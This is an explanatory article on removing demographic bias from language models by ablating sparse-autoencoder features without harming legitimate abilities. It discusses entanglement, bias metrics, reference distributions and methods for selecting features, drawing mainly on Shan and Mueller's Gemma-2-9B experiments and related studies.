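# Removing demographic bias from language models without damaging their abilities: entanglement and worst-case drops

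## What it means for bias and ability to be entangled

Demographic bias in a language model is a tendency to connect people's race, gender or other group membership with something it has no bearing on, such as their job. Models learn these connections from the human writing they are trained on, as they learn almost everything else they can do. Researchers have tried to remove the bias by retraining the model or by correcting its answers afterwards. A newer approach finds the internal features that carry the bias and switches them off while the model runs. This avoids the expense of retraining, but it can damage the model's abilities if they depend on the same features. Bias and ability are entangled when changing the bias necessarily changes an ability that one wants to keep.

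Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied a case in which both bias and ability are easy to see. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google model with about nine billion parameters, lists of eight job titles and told it to write a label after each one. Each of the 41 professions came up eight times. When the labels were levels of education, from high school to doctoral, the model answered "doctoral" every time for lawyers. For teachers, it answered "bachelor" six times and "master" twice. These answers are sensible. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 87.3% of American lawyers hold a doctoral or professional degree. Elementary school teachers divide almost evenly between a bachelor's degree (43.4%) and a master's (47.0%), and the master's degree has a larger lead among secondary school teachers. These figures cover the degrees workers hold,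 which the Bureau distinguishes from the degree a job typically requires, and the prompt didn't specify which of the two the model should give.

Shan and Mueller also had the model label the same job titles with either "Male" or "Female", or with one of four racial labels. No answer is right, because a job title like "engineer" or "janitor" does not determine a person's gender or race, but the prompt offered no way to decline. Gemma-2-9B still distributed the labels very unevenly from job to job.

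A company that screens applications with such a model has good reason to stop it from pairing jobs with genders and races. But the model should still answer questions about degrees, since a student may need to know what lawyers study. Demographic recognition, the ability to tell which group a name or text refers to, is also worth keeping. Shan and Mueller mention translation and information retrieval as settings where a model has to identify minority names correctly.

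### Features and why they are hard to isolate

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers that arise on the way are the model's activations. Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, and this total is the residual stream. In slightly simplified form, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as

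$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of the part of layer $k$ that moves information between positions in the text, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of the part that transforms information at a single position. Because these are all added into the same sum, all later layers can use any information about gender that an early layer adds, alongside the information used to work out degrees.

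A single entry in such a vector is a neuron. Most neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, rather than to one thing such as "female". Researchers therefore look for features, which in most of this work are directions in the space of activations, each involving many neurons. If $\phi$ is such a direction, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$, and adding or subtracting a multiple of $\phi$ should change the model's output to match. A bias feature is one whose activity pushes the model towards an irrelevant demographic association. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several places where the model encodes it, so deleting that direction may not remove the behaviour.

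The usual explanation for the overloaded neurons is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions can fit only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles, and a model can use these to hold more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere, because each one slightly affects the readings of its neighbours. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a stored feature is useful only to the extent that its value can be recovered despite this interference. Superposition certainly occurs in small artificial networks, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several things even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

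Neurons clearly do several jobs, whatever the cause. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this sharing in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of the model in the job experiment. For each of four parts of speech, they picked the 80 neurons with the highest average activation. About 38% of all the neurons picked were in all four sets. Switching off the "noun" neurons would therefore also switch off many of the "verb" neurons.

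A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this mixture. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, which is the sparse code. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few numbers that are not zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

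$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the non-negative number in the sparse code that gives the feature's strength, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In the standard version, training minimises the squared length of $\epsilon(x)$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the $f_i(x)$. The penalty keeps most features silent on any given token. Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean. People, or other programs, label them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

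Ablation means removing a feature's contribution while the model runs. With an SAE, this usually means setting $f_i(x)$ to zero, so that the later layers receive $x - f_i(x)\,v_i$ instead of $x$. If the researcher keeps the error term $\epsilon(x)$, any bias in it remains.

SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do, but not completely. In the part-of-speech test, Fereidouni and colleagues found that the overlap fell from about 38% to about 18% with an SAE of some 16,000 features, and further with a larger one. A concept may also not appear as a feature at all. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, interventions on a model's activations showed that information about race affected the decisions, yet the SAEs isolated no race feature. Either the information is spread over many features or those particular autoencoders were inadequate.

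### Measuring the bias

To say that an ablation has reduced bias, one needs a number for it. For the job tasks Shan and Mueller use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers lies from a reference distribution:

$$KL(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of the model's answers that fall in category $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share in the reference. The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits. For gender, the reference is an even split. If the model answers "male" for carpenters every time, the sum is $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5)$, or 1 bit, because the "female" category contributes nothing. A job with 75% "male" answers scores 0.19 bits, and one with an even split scores zero.

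Shan and Mueller average this score over the professions. Before any ablation, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.686 bits for gender, although its answers across all professions were fairly close to even, at 57% "male" and 43% "female". Both can be true because a model that called half the jobs male and the other half female would be balanced overall but still score the maximum of 1 bit on every job. For race, the average was 0.910 bits, which Shan and Mueller also report as 0.455 of the highest possible value. This matches the maximum of 2 bits for four labels compared with an even split.

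An even split would make no sense for education, so the reference is the Bureau's record of the degrees people hold. The "bias" score therefore measures errors about the distribution of degrees, which may or may not count as bias. The model always answered "doctoral" for lawyers, which scores about 0.20 bits because 12.7% of real lawyers are recorded at some other level. For elementary school teachers, the model's mix of 75% "bachelor" and 25% "master" scores 0.36 bits, and answering "bachelor" every time would score 1.20.

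The formula also fails to give a finite result when the model chooses an answer that has a zero in the reference. The Bureau records 0.0% of elementary school teachers as having no more than a high school diploma. If a model answers "high school" for a teacher even once, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. A finite result requires replacing the zero with a tiny number, and the result then depends on that number. With one in a million, a job whose answers all fall in a category recorded as zero scores about 20 bits, and a smaller substitute gives a higher score.

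### Three kinds of entanglement

People use the word "entangled" for at least three different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

In the plainest case, the same part of the model serves both bias and ability. Marks and colleagues found this with neurons when they trained a classifier on top of Gemma-2-2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They used only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the job perfectly. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in both jobs, the classifier got the profession right in 67.7% of cases, but its output matched the person's gender in 81.9%, so it had mostly learned gender. When they removed the 43 neurons most responsible for this, accuracy on profession fell to 65.1% and the match with gender rose to 84.3%. They explain that the neurons most involved in gender were also useful for profession.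 When they instead removed 43 SAE features chosen by the same criterion, accuracy on profession rose to 80.8% and the match with gender fell to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Whether two functions share a unit depends on how one divides the model, and a finer division may separate functions that a coarser one could not. If they still share a unit at the finest division available, choosing different features to delete will not help, but one can weaken a feature instead of deleting it. Fereidouni and colleagues found that partial suppression removed a concept with less harm to other concepts than full zeroing in most of their comparisons. One can also suppress the feature only in contexts where the demographic association is irrelevant, which is how Shan and Mueller define the goal of debiasing.

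Two features can also serve different functions but have directions that overlap. Let the unit vectors $a$ and $b$ be the directions of a feature that supports some ability and a bias feature, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the activation is $x = \alpha a + \beta b$. The simplest way to remove the bias feature is to project $x$ onto the space orthogonal to $b$. This leaves $\alpha(a - cb)$, whose strength along $a$ is $\alpha(1 - c^2)$. The ability feature therefore loses 4% of its strength when $c = 0.2$ and about half when $c = 0.7$.

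An oblique projection can fix this problem. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses one to remove the unwanted direction at a slant, so that the direction needed for the task stays the same. In the example above, the projection sends $b$ to zero and leaves $a$ unchanged. This is possible unless the two directions coincide, in which case no projection can remove one and keep the other.

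The remaining possibility is that two things go together in the world rather than inside the model. According to Data USA's *Elementary & middle school teachers*, 79.8% of these teachers in the United States were women in 2022. A researcher who looks for gender features by checking what is active in texts about women will therefore also find features about teaching, even if the model represents the two separately. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a system that screens CVs, where erasing gender from the system's representations can harm its predictions of profession because many professions are strongly associated with one gender.

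Some of the loss in such cases is the intended effect of removing the bias, not damage. A model that guesses "female" for every American elementary or middle school teacher will be right about 80% of the time, and a model without the stereotype will do worse on that test. The remedy is to choose features by what they mean and to measure the result on data without the correlation, as Marks and colleagues did. In a version of their method that relied on human judgement alone, they inspected the 46 features behind the Gemma classifier's decisions, judged 43 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. Accuracy on the balanced set rose to 76.0%, then to 95.0% after they retrained the classifier's final stage on the same one-sided biographies. This was as high as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start, and the predictions matched gender at a rate near chance. Gender and profession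 were therefore separable inside the model even though they had been perfectly correlated in the training data.

### The disagreement over education

Shan and Mueller reach two different conclusions about how far bias can be separated from ability. In their abstract, which is the same in the version they presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, they conclude that ablation can achieve "surgical debiasing without compromising core model capabilities". In an appendix, they write that for education "clean separation is currently infeasible" with existing ablation methods, because educational reasoning and bias are deeply entangled. Clean separation here means removing the bias with no loss in the abilities to be kept, either on average or in any single case. The first conclusion rests mainly on average results for gender and race, and the second on a single worst drop of 39.9 "units".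 For race, they also describe stereotyping and recognition as mechanistically independent in one place and deeply entangled in another.

The two verdicts need not contradict each other, since an average and a worst case can both be correct. But the abstract makes no exception for education, and most people would count knowing what lawyers study among a model's core capabilities. For gender and race, Shan and Mueller could compare the bias in the job task with a separate ability, recognising names. For education they have only one number, the divergence from the Bureau's figures, which reflects both bias and ability. When it rises, the model may have become more prejudiced about who has which degree, or it may just have become worse at answering the question.

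The definition of entanglement also includes the word "necessarily", which makes entanglement a claim about every possible intervention, while an experiment tries only a few. One method that removed the bias and left the answers about degrees intact would refute the claim. A failed ablation supports it much more weakly, because zeroing 100 features per layer, as Shan and Mueller did, may do harm that a finer method would avoid.

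## Deciding what to remove and what to keep

Whether an ablation has harmed a model depends on what the model should have kept. A model that could no longer represent gender at all would have no basis for assuming that carpenters are men, but it would also have no basis for choosing between "he" and "she" when translating a sentence about a named woman. The claim that a model's bias is gone therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which uses of demographic information are legitimate.

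### The selectivity criterion

To reduce a feature's influence only where it is causally irrelevant, as Shan and Mueller intend, one has to measure that influence. They use the indirect effect of a feature $f$ on a task $T$:

$$\text{IE}(T, f) = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid \text{do}(f = 0))$$

The first term uses the probability of the answer's first token, $y$, when the model runs normally, and the second uses that token's probability when the researcher sets the feature to zero. If "Male" has a probability of 0.9 after "carpenter" and ablating a feature lowers this to 0.5, the indirect effect is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. Shan and Mueller approximate the indirect effect with integrated gradients, which avoids ablating every feature separately.

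Their criterion is that a feature's indirect effect should be zero on tasks where the feature is causally irrelevant and nonzero on tasks where it is relevant.

If a model uses the same feature for stereotyping and for legitimate tasks, deleting it everywhere removes its effect on both. Shan and Mueller nevertheless look for features they can ablate everywhere without harming legitimate tasks. They can succeed only if the model uses different features for stereotyping and for recognising groups.

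The second condition is also weak. If a feature's effect on name recognition falls from 2 to 0.01, the effect still differs from zero, although the feature now contributes almost nothing. The criterion therefore needs a limit on how much of the ability can be lost.

Anyone using the criterion has to decide for each task whether group membership is relevant. Shan and Mueller count it as relevant when the model matches names to races or genders, irrelevant when it matches jobs to races or genders, and sometimes relevant when it matches jobs to levels of education.

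Names and jobs are treated differently because of a judgement about how people use them, not because of the statistics. People often choose a name partly to signal gender, so reading gender from a name is part of understanding it, whereas "teacher" means the same for a man and a woman. To build their list of Asian names, Shan and Mueller began with first names that had a probability above 0.7 of belonging to an Asian person. The link between teaching and gender is about as strong, since 79.8% of American elementary and middle school teachers are women. The prompts are also the same apart from the words to be labelled, and the model has to pick "Male" or "Female" for each word on a list.

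Even for names, whether to remove or keep the information depends on what the model is for. In a program that ranks job applicants, the name may be what leads to discrimination.

Education has no clear target because the right answer depends on the job. A lawyer in the United States normally needs a law degree, so answering "doctoral" for lawyers reflects knowledge. Gemma-2-9B also chose "doctoral" for CEOs 62% of the time, which looks more like an assumption about status, since no law requires a CEO to have a doctorate. The same feature could support both answers, in which case the criterion would require it to have an effect for lawyers and none for CEOs. However, Shan and Mueller treat all 41 jobs as one task with one average score. Separating the jobs that require a qualification from those that don't would give at least the first group a target.

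### What the reference distribution assumes

The choice of reference for the KL divergence is also a choice about fairness. Suppose three models label elementary and middle school teachers. One splits its answers evenly, another matches the American workforce, and the last always answers "female". Their scores in bits depend on the reference:

| Share of "female" answers | Score against an even split | Score against the actual workforce |
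|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.32 |
| 79.8% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.33 |

The model that always answers "female" is by far the most biased when measured against an even split, but when measured against the workforce's gender split, its bias is close to that of the model with no gender preference. An ablation that turned the always-"female" model into the one with no preference would therefore remove all the bias by the first measure but almost none by the second.

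For race, Shan and Mueller's even split assigns a quarter each to "Black", "White", "Asian" and "Hispanic", which doesn't match the American population. A model that ignored the job and always answered in proportion to the population would therefore count as biased. The even split is right if the aim is equal representation, but population shares would be a better reference for testing whether the job influences the label. The divergence also ignores the direction of an imbalance. Answers that are 80% "male" score the same against an even split as answers that are 80% "female", so a reversed stereotype counts as much as the original.

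A lower education score means that the answers have moved closer to the labour statistics, while a lower gender score means that they have moved closer to parity, regardless of the workforce's actual makeup. Both reference points are defensible, but the two scores measure different kinds of improvement. Shan and Mueller acknowledge that such measures do not cover every notion of fairness.

### When a group difference is the right answer

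Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish descriptive, normative and correlation tasks, a distinction that explains much of this trouble. Descriptive questions concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative questions concern values, such as whom an employer should hire. Correlation tasks leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The prompts about jobs and gender are correlation tasks, since they ask for a label without giving any purpose for it. Wang and colleagues built no tests of this kind because they consider the task underspecified. They point out that associating women with shopping may be harmful, but a model needs to know of the association to recognise the stereotype.

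They use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to treat groups differently where this is appropriate. The compulsory draft in the United States, for example, applies to men and not to women. Their eight benchmarks each have 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it treats them the same. If $A$ is the number of correct answers to the first kind, and $W$ is the number of times the model wrongly favours a group on the second kind, the two scores are

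$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model that always treats groups identically scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that correctly differentiates between groups on every question that calls for it, but also picks a group on every question that doesn't, scores 1 on DiffAware and only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Older tests mostly miss this ability. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the idea that any difference in treatment is unfair. Gemma-2-9B, the model in Shan and Mueller's main experiment, scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on two popular ones but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

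Researchers disagree about the cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models have the ability but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They had models label each question as calling for equal or different treatment before answering it with the label in view. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They also switched off the 100 neurons in each layer most associated with the "different treatment" label, which lowered DiffAware by 17.11% on average. Switching off those most associated with "equal treatment" lowered accuracy on the equal-treatment questions by 34.89%. Switching off random neurons had much less effect in both cases.

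This is some evidence that intervening inside a model can damage legitimate distinctions between groups. But Zhang and colleagues found the neurons by changing the label in the prompt, and they chose a new set for each question, so the neurons may encode that label rather than the model's own judgement about fairness.

Models are bad at sorting the questions themselves. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, whether questions required it to recognise a group difference. Religion is relevant, for example, when a Catholic diocese hires a director of religious education, but ethnicity is not relevant when a company hires a software engineer. The model answered "yes" to 88.6% of the questions, although "yes" was the right answer to only 50.2%. On questions where groups should be treated the same, it was right 11.3% of the time. Training raised that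 figure to 72.6% and overall accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Because almost a third of the answers were still wrong, people have to draw up the lists themselves.

In medicine, a list of topics is not enough. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, asked Gemma-2-2B to write 500 short case histories of patients with gestational hypertension, a form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The condition is more common among Black patients, but the model made the patient Black in 85% of cases. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 71%, and zeroing a single SAE feature that responds to mentions of Black identity lowered it to 52%. The target cannot be zero, and whether 52% is too high or too low depends on the share among real patients, though Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as better.

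The same association between race and gestational hypertension should not influence a model when it estimates one patient's risk from their notes. Ahsan and Wallace want the model to base its estimate on the patient's history rather than on how common a condition is in the population. They also say they do not want to remove race from the model completely, because doing so could make it ignore clinical features associated with race. The association should therefore be kept for one task and removed for another.

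Some demographic associations in medicine should be removed everywhere because they are false. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about racial misconceptions in medicine, five times each. All four produced examples of race-based medicine that research has debunked.

### Less awareness of race, more bias

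*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against trying to avoid all these decisions by making the model ignore race wherever it is not plainly relevant. The researchers compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which had been trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Their 9,232 prompts tested whether the models linked "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons.

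Explicit prompts tested how far the model agreed with statements such as that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts had the model pair the words itself. An unbiased model would almost never agree with the explicit statements and would pair the words at random, giving "black" the negative word about 50% of the time. Alignment lowered explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

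To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts in a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They inserted them into a separate prompt, in place of a blank word, and asked whether the word referred to race or colour. Their race-blindness score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". The aligned model scored 0.188 and the base model −0.022, so the aligned model represented the words more as colours. With names that suggest a race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it could still represent race but did not do so when the words were ambiguous.

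Sun and colleagues then made the aligned 8B model more aware of race. They recorded its activations for the text "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the implicit prompts. Bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the substitution worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered bias to 42.4%, slightly below the 50% expected from random pairing. The fine-tuned models also showed less explicit bias, but they followed instructions less reliably. The share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7% when they trained only the early layers, and to 16.8% when they trained all of them.

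Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race triggers the restraint a model learns during alignment, so reading "black" as a colour does not trigger it. The substitution experiment supports this better than the fine-tuning does, because some of the fine-tuning examples also described discrimination and may have taught the model more than the meaning of two words.

The main objection is that the implicit test may measure associations with colour rather than race. Many revolvers are black, so a model may pair the two words because it reads "black" as a colour. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. When they used names instead, the aligned 70B model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. Their result therefore shows that a harmful-looking association can survive, and even grow, when the model no longer detects that the subject may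 be race, but not that alignment makes models more prejudiced in general.

A medical study also suggests that erasing a model's recognition of a demographic trait, or just the visible signs of that recognition, is not the same as erasing bias. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), models that had the option of not naming a patient's sex named it less often, but differences in their diagnoses remained.

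If Sun and colleagues are right, a race feature can affect the answer to a stereotyping question by helping the model avoid the stereotype. The selectivity criterion would still mark that feature for removal, because its indirect effect is not zero on a task where race is irrelevant. One therefore has to check whether the feature pushes the model towards the stereotype or away from it.

### Competence and group membership

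A hiring program should consider an applicant's competence and disregard their race, which is difficult if the two are entangled in the model. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how models represent a user's expertise and whether demographic details change that representation. They call an attribute causally irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of expertise once profession and education are held constant. By this test, race, gender and socioeconomic status are irrelevant, but education is relevant. The model should therefore use education as evidence here, whereas in the job-labelling experiment education was the prediction target.

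They averaged a model's activations over sentences from an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average over sentences from a novice. The difference is a direction $e$. The expertise score of a new text is the length of its activation $h$ along that direction:

$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

Fuentes and Mueller gave Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B work-related questions from 20 professions, adding a short statement about the user. A relevant profession raised the score in nearly all cases, as it should.

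Fuentes and Mueller then changed $e$ directly to see whether it affected behaviour. Adding a multiple of $e$ made the models' answers harder to read, which is consistent with writing for an expert. Changing $e$ also affected a different task, in which the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6% of the applicants normally, 74.6% with $e$ added, and 24.8% with it subtracted. Gemma-2-9B recommended 78.4% both normally and with $e$ added, but 52.7% with it subtracted.

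The evidence that race and gender shift the estimate is less clear. In their main discussion, Fuentes and Mueller report that Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, and that Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. But in the caption to the same results, they report no significant differences by race or gender. In the hiring task, where only the names on the CVs signalled race and gender, Gemma-2-9B's average scores for the four groups were between 67.01 and 67.28, and neither the scores nor the hiring rates differed significantly. The evidence is stronger for socioeconomic status, which also affected how hard the models' answers were to read.

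Even a clear shift would not prove that competence and group membership share a representation. The model might use group membership to estimate expertise, or the directions for the two might overlap. Testing a removal method could help distinguish these explanations, but Fuentes and Mueller did not test one. In either case, deleting $e$ would be the wrong remedy because the model would also lose its response to real qualifications. The intervention should remove the influence of race on the estimate and keep the influence of profession.

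### Writing the two lists

A team can settle these questions before it touches the model:

1. Describe tasks, not topics. "Gender" is too broad to go on either list, but "choose a pronoun for a named person" and "rank these applicants" are specific enough.
2. For each task, write down which attribute may influence which part of the answer, and give the reason, such as a law or medical evidence. Split any task that needs two verdicts, as with the degrees of lawyers and chief executives.
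3. For each entry on the remove-list, choose the reference distribution and the score at which to stop.
4. For each entry on the keep-list, set the largest acceptable loss, both on average and in any single case. Gemma-2-9B identified race from names with 94.9% accuracy before ablation, for example, so the team might accept 93% overall but no drop of more than five points for any one group.
5. Write test questions in pairs that mention the same group, where it matters in one question and not in the other. Add some where it is unclear whether the question is about a group at all.
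6. Fix both lists before running the first ablation. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a damaged ability was never worth keeping.

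## Finding the features that carry bias

Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and one common set of SAEs divides the residual stream of each layer into 16,384 features. That makes almost 700,000 candidates, too many to inspect by hand, so Shan and Mueller score the features automatically and ablate the 100 highest-scoring ones in each layer they treat. They compare attribution scores, which estimate how much a feature changes the probability of the model's answer, with correlation scores, which measure how closely a feature's activity follows a demographic label.

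### Attribution

The attribution score estimates the indirect effect, since computing exact values for all features would take hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt. The estimate uses gradients, which a single backward pass through the network computes for all features. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as the feature gets slightly stronger. The simplest method, attribution patching, multiplies each feature's gradient by its strength.

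This works only if the effect grows in a straight line. Suppose the log-probability rises by 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level, and suppose the feature's actual strength is 3. Zeroing the feature would lower the log-probability by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient at several points between zero and the actual strength $a$, and averaging:

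$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(f) = a \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left. \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial f} \right|_{f = \frac{k}{N} a}$$

Marks and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs and use $N = 10$. In the example, the gradient is 1 at four of the ten points and 0 at the other six, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, close to the true value. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

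Shan and Mueller apply integrated gradients at the last token of each name or job title, just before the hyphen that separates it from the label. Because the baseline is zero, a feature that is inactive at that token always scores zero. They then rank the features by the absolute value of their scores, so a feature that lowers the probability of the answer can rank as high as one that raises it. If the model calls carpenters male, for example, the ablation can remove both features that make "Male" more likely and features that make it less likely.

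A feature can also score highly just because it makes the model more likely to write a label, even if it has no influence on the choice between "Male" and "Female". This happens because Shan and Mueller use the probability of one answer. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in a test of grammar by measuring the difference between the log-probabilities of two verb forms, such as "are" and "is". A feature that raises both log-probabilities equally doesn't change the difference.

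### Correlation

The correlation score is Pearson's coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength on item $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the item has the demographic label and 0 if it doesn't. Shan and Mueller again rank features by absolute value, so a feature that becomes inactive for women counts as much as one that becomes active for them.

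In the main version of Shan and Mueller's prompt, the label comes last, so $g_i$ records the model's own prediction. A correlation feature for "female" is then one that is active on the jobs the model goes on to label female. It may represent gender, but it may also represent care work or office work. Shan and Mueller also ran a version in which the model writes the label first, as in "Female - nurse", so $g_i$ records a label that is already in the text.

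Suppose the model labels 43% of the 328 job titles "Female", including all eight appearances of "nurse". A feature that is equally active on those eight and silent everywhere else has a correlation of only 0.18, while one that is active on half of all the "Female" items and nothing else has a correlation of 0.60. The method therefore favours features that cover many stereotypically female jobs over detectors of single jobs, which is sensible. But the titles include only 41 different jobs, a small sample for so many features. A job detector behaves much the same way each time a job appears, so there are closer to 41 independent observations than 328. In a sample of 41, unrelated quantities have a correlation stronger than 0.31 about 5% of the time. If a few thousand features in a layer are active on any of the titles, chance alone could produce more than 100 correlations of that strength.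 This estimate is rough because feature activity is far from normally distributed. The problem is smaller in the recognition tasks, which use 400 names.

### Why the methods find different features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly make the model write certain words. They projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it seems to promote. The input score is the share of the tokens most strongly activating the feature that are on this list. The output score is how much amplifying the feature raises the top token on the list, measured by a combination of probability and rank.

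Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found few with both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse pattern. For example, a feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as it might after the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

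Correlation depends only on when a feature is active, so it readily selects input features. Attribution measures only a feature's effect on the answer, so it tends to select output features, although it will also select an input feature that later layers use. However, the output score is measured by amplifying features, and a feature that has a large effect when amplified may have little effect when removed.

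Information about stereotypes also becomes readable well before it has its greatest effect. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether an answer followed a stereotype or the facts. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, whereas attribution peaked in the last layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the two peaks were 48% of the model's depth apart. The late attribution peak is expected because the last layer's activations determine the output directly, but the gap means that searches for readable information and for influence will concentrate on different layers.

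Shan and Mueller built two more sets from these lists. The intersection contains the features on both the attribution list and the correlation list. In theory it is the most precise set, because its features both correlate with the demographic group and affect the answer, but it may miss much of the bias. The non-overlap set contains the attribution features that are not on the correlation list. Ablating it has nearly the same effect on race and gender bias as ablating the whole attribution list, so the shared features contribute little to attribution's success in reducing these biases.

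Steering means strengthening or weakening features to control what a model writes. Work on steering has mostly chosen features by their activity. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the usual method as comparing a feature's average activity on texts with and without the desired property. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also checks influence. It keeps the 300 features whose activation frequency differs most between task prompts and neutral ones, then discards those that barely change the model's output. This is close to Shan and Mueller's intersection, except that it tests influence by intervening on each feature and measures the effect on the whole output distribution instead of one answer.

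### How many features to remove

Shan and Mueller justify the number 100 by what they call attribution mass. They added up the absolute attribution of every feature in a layer and calculated the top features' share of the total. In most layers, the top 100 accounted for 75–85%, and the next 100 typically added only 5–10%. In layer 0, the top 100 accounted for only about 30%, so attribution there is spread over many more features.

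If the list is too short, bias can remain in the features left off it. SAEs make this more likely because they sometimes split one concept into several features, and only a few of those rank near the top. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the top features by statistical score alone is not the best choice for steering, and that adding split features may improve the results.

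If the list is too long, the ablation removes features that have little to do with bias. Ablating the top 100 features could remove a large part of what an SAE represents on a given token, even though 100 is under 1% of a 16,384-feature SAE. In the Gemma SAEs that Tumurchuluun and colleagues used, only about 158 features are active on a typical token, though the top 100 won't all be active on the same one. In a test on sentences with pronouns, Shan and Mueller ablated features in every other layer and described this as the procedure of their main experiment, which would come to 2,100 features in total.

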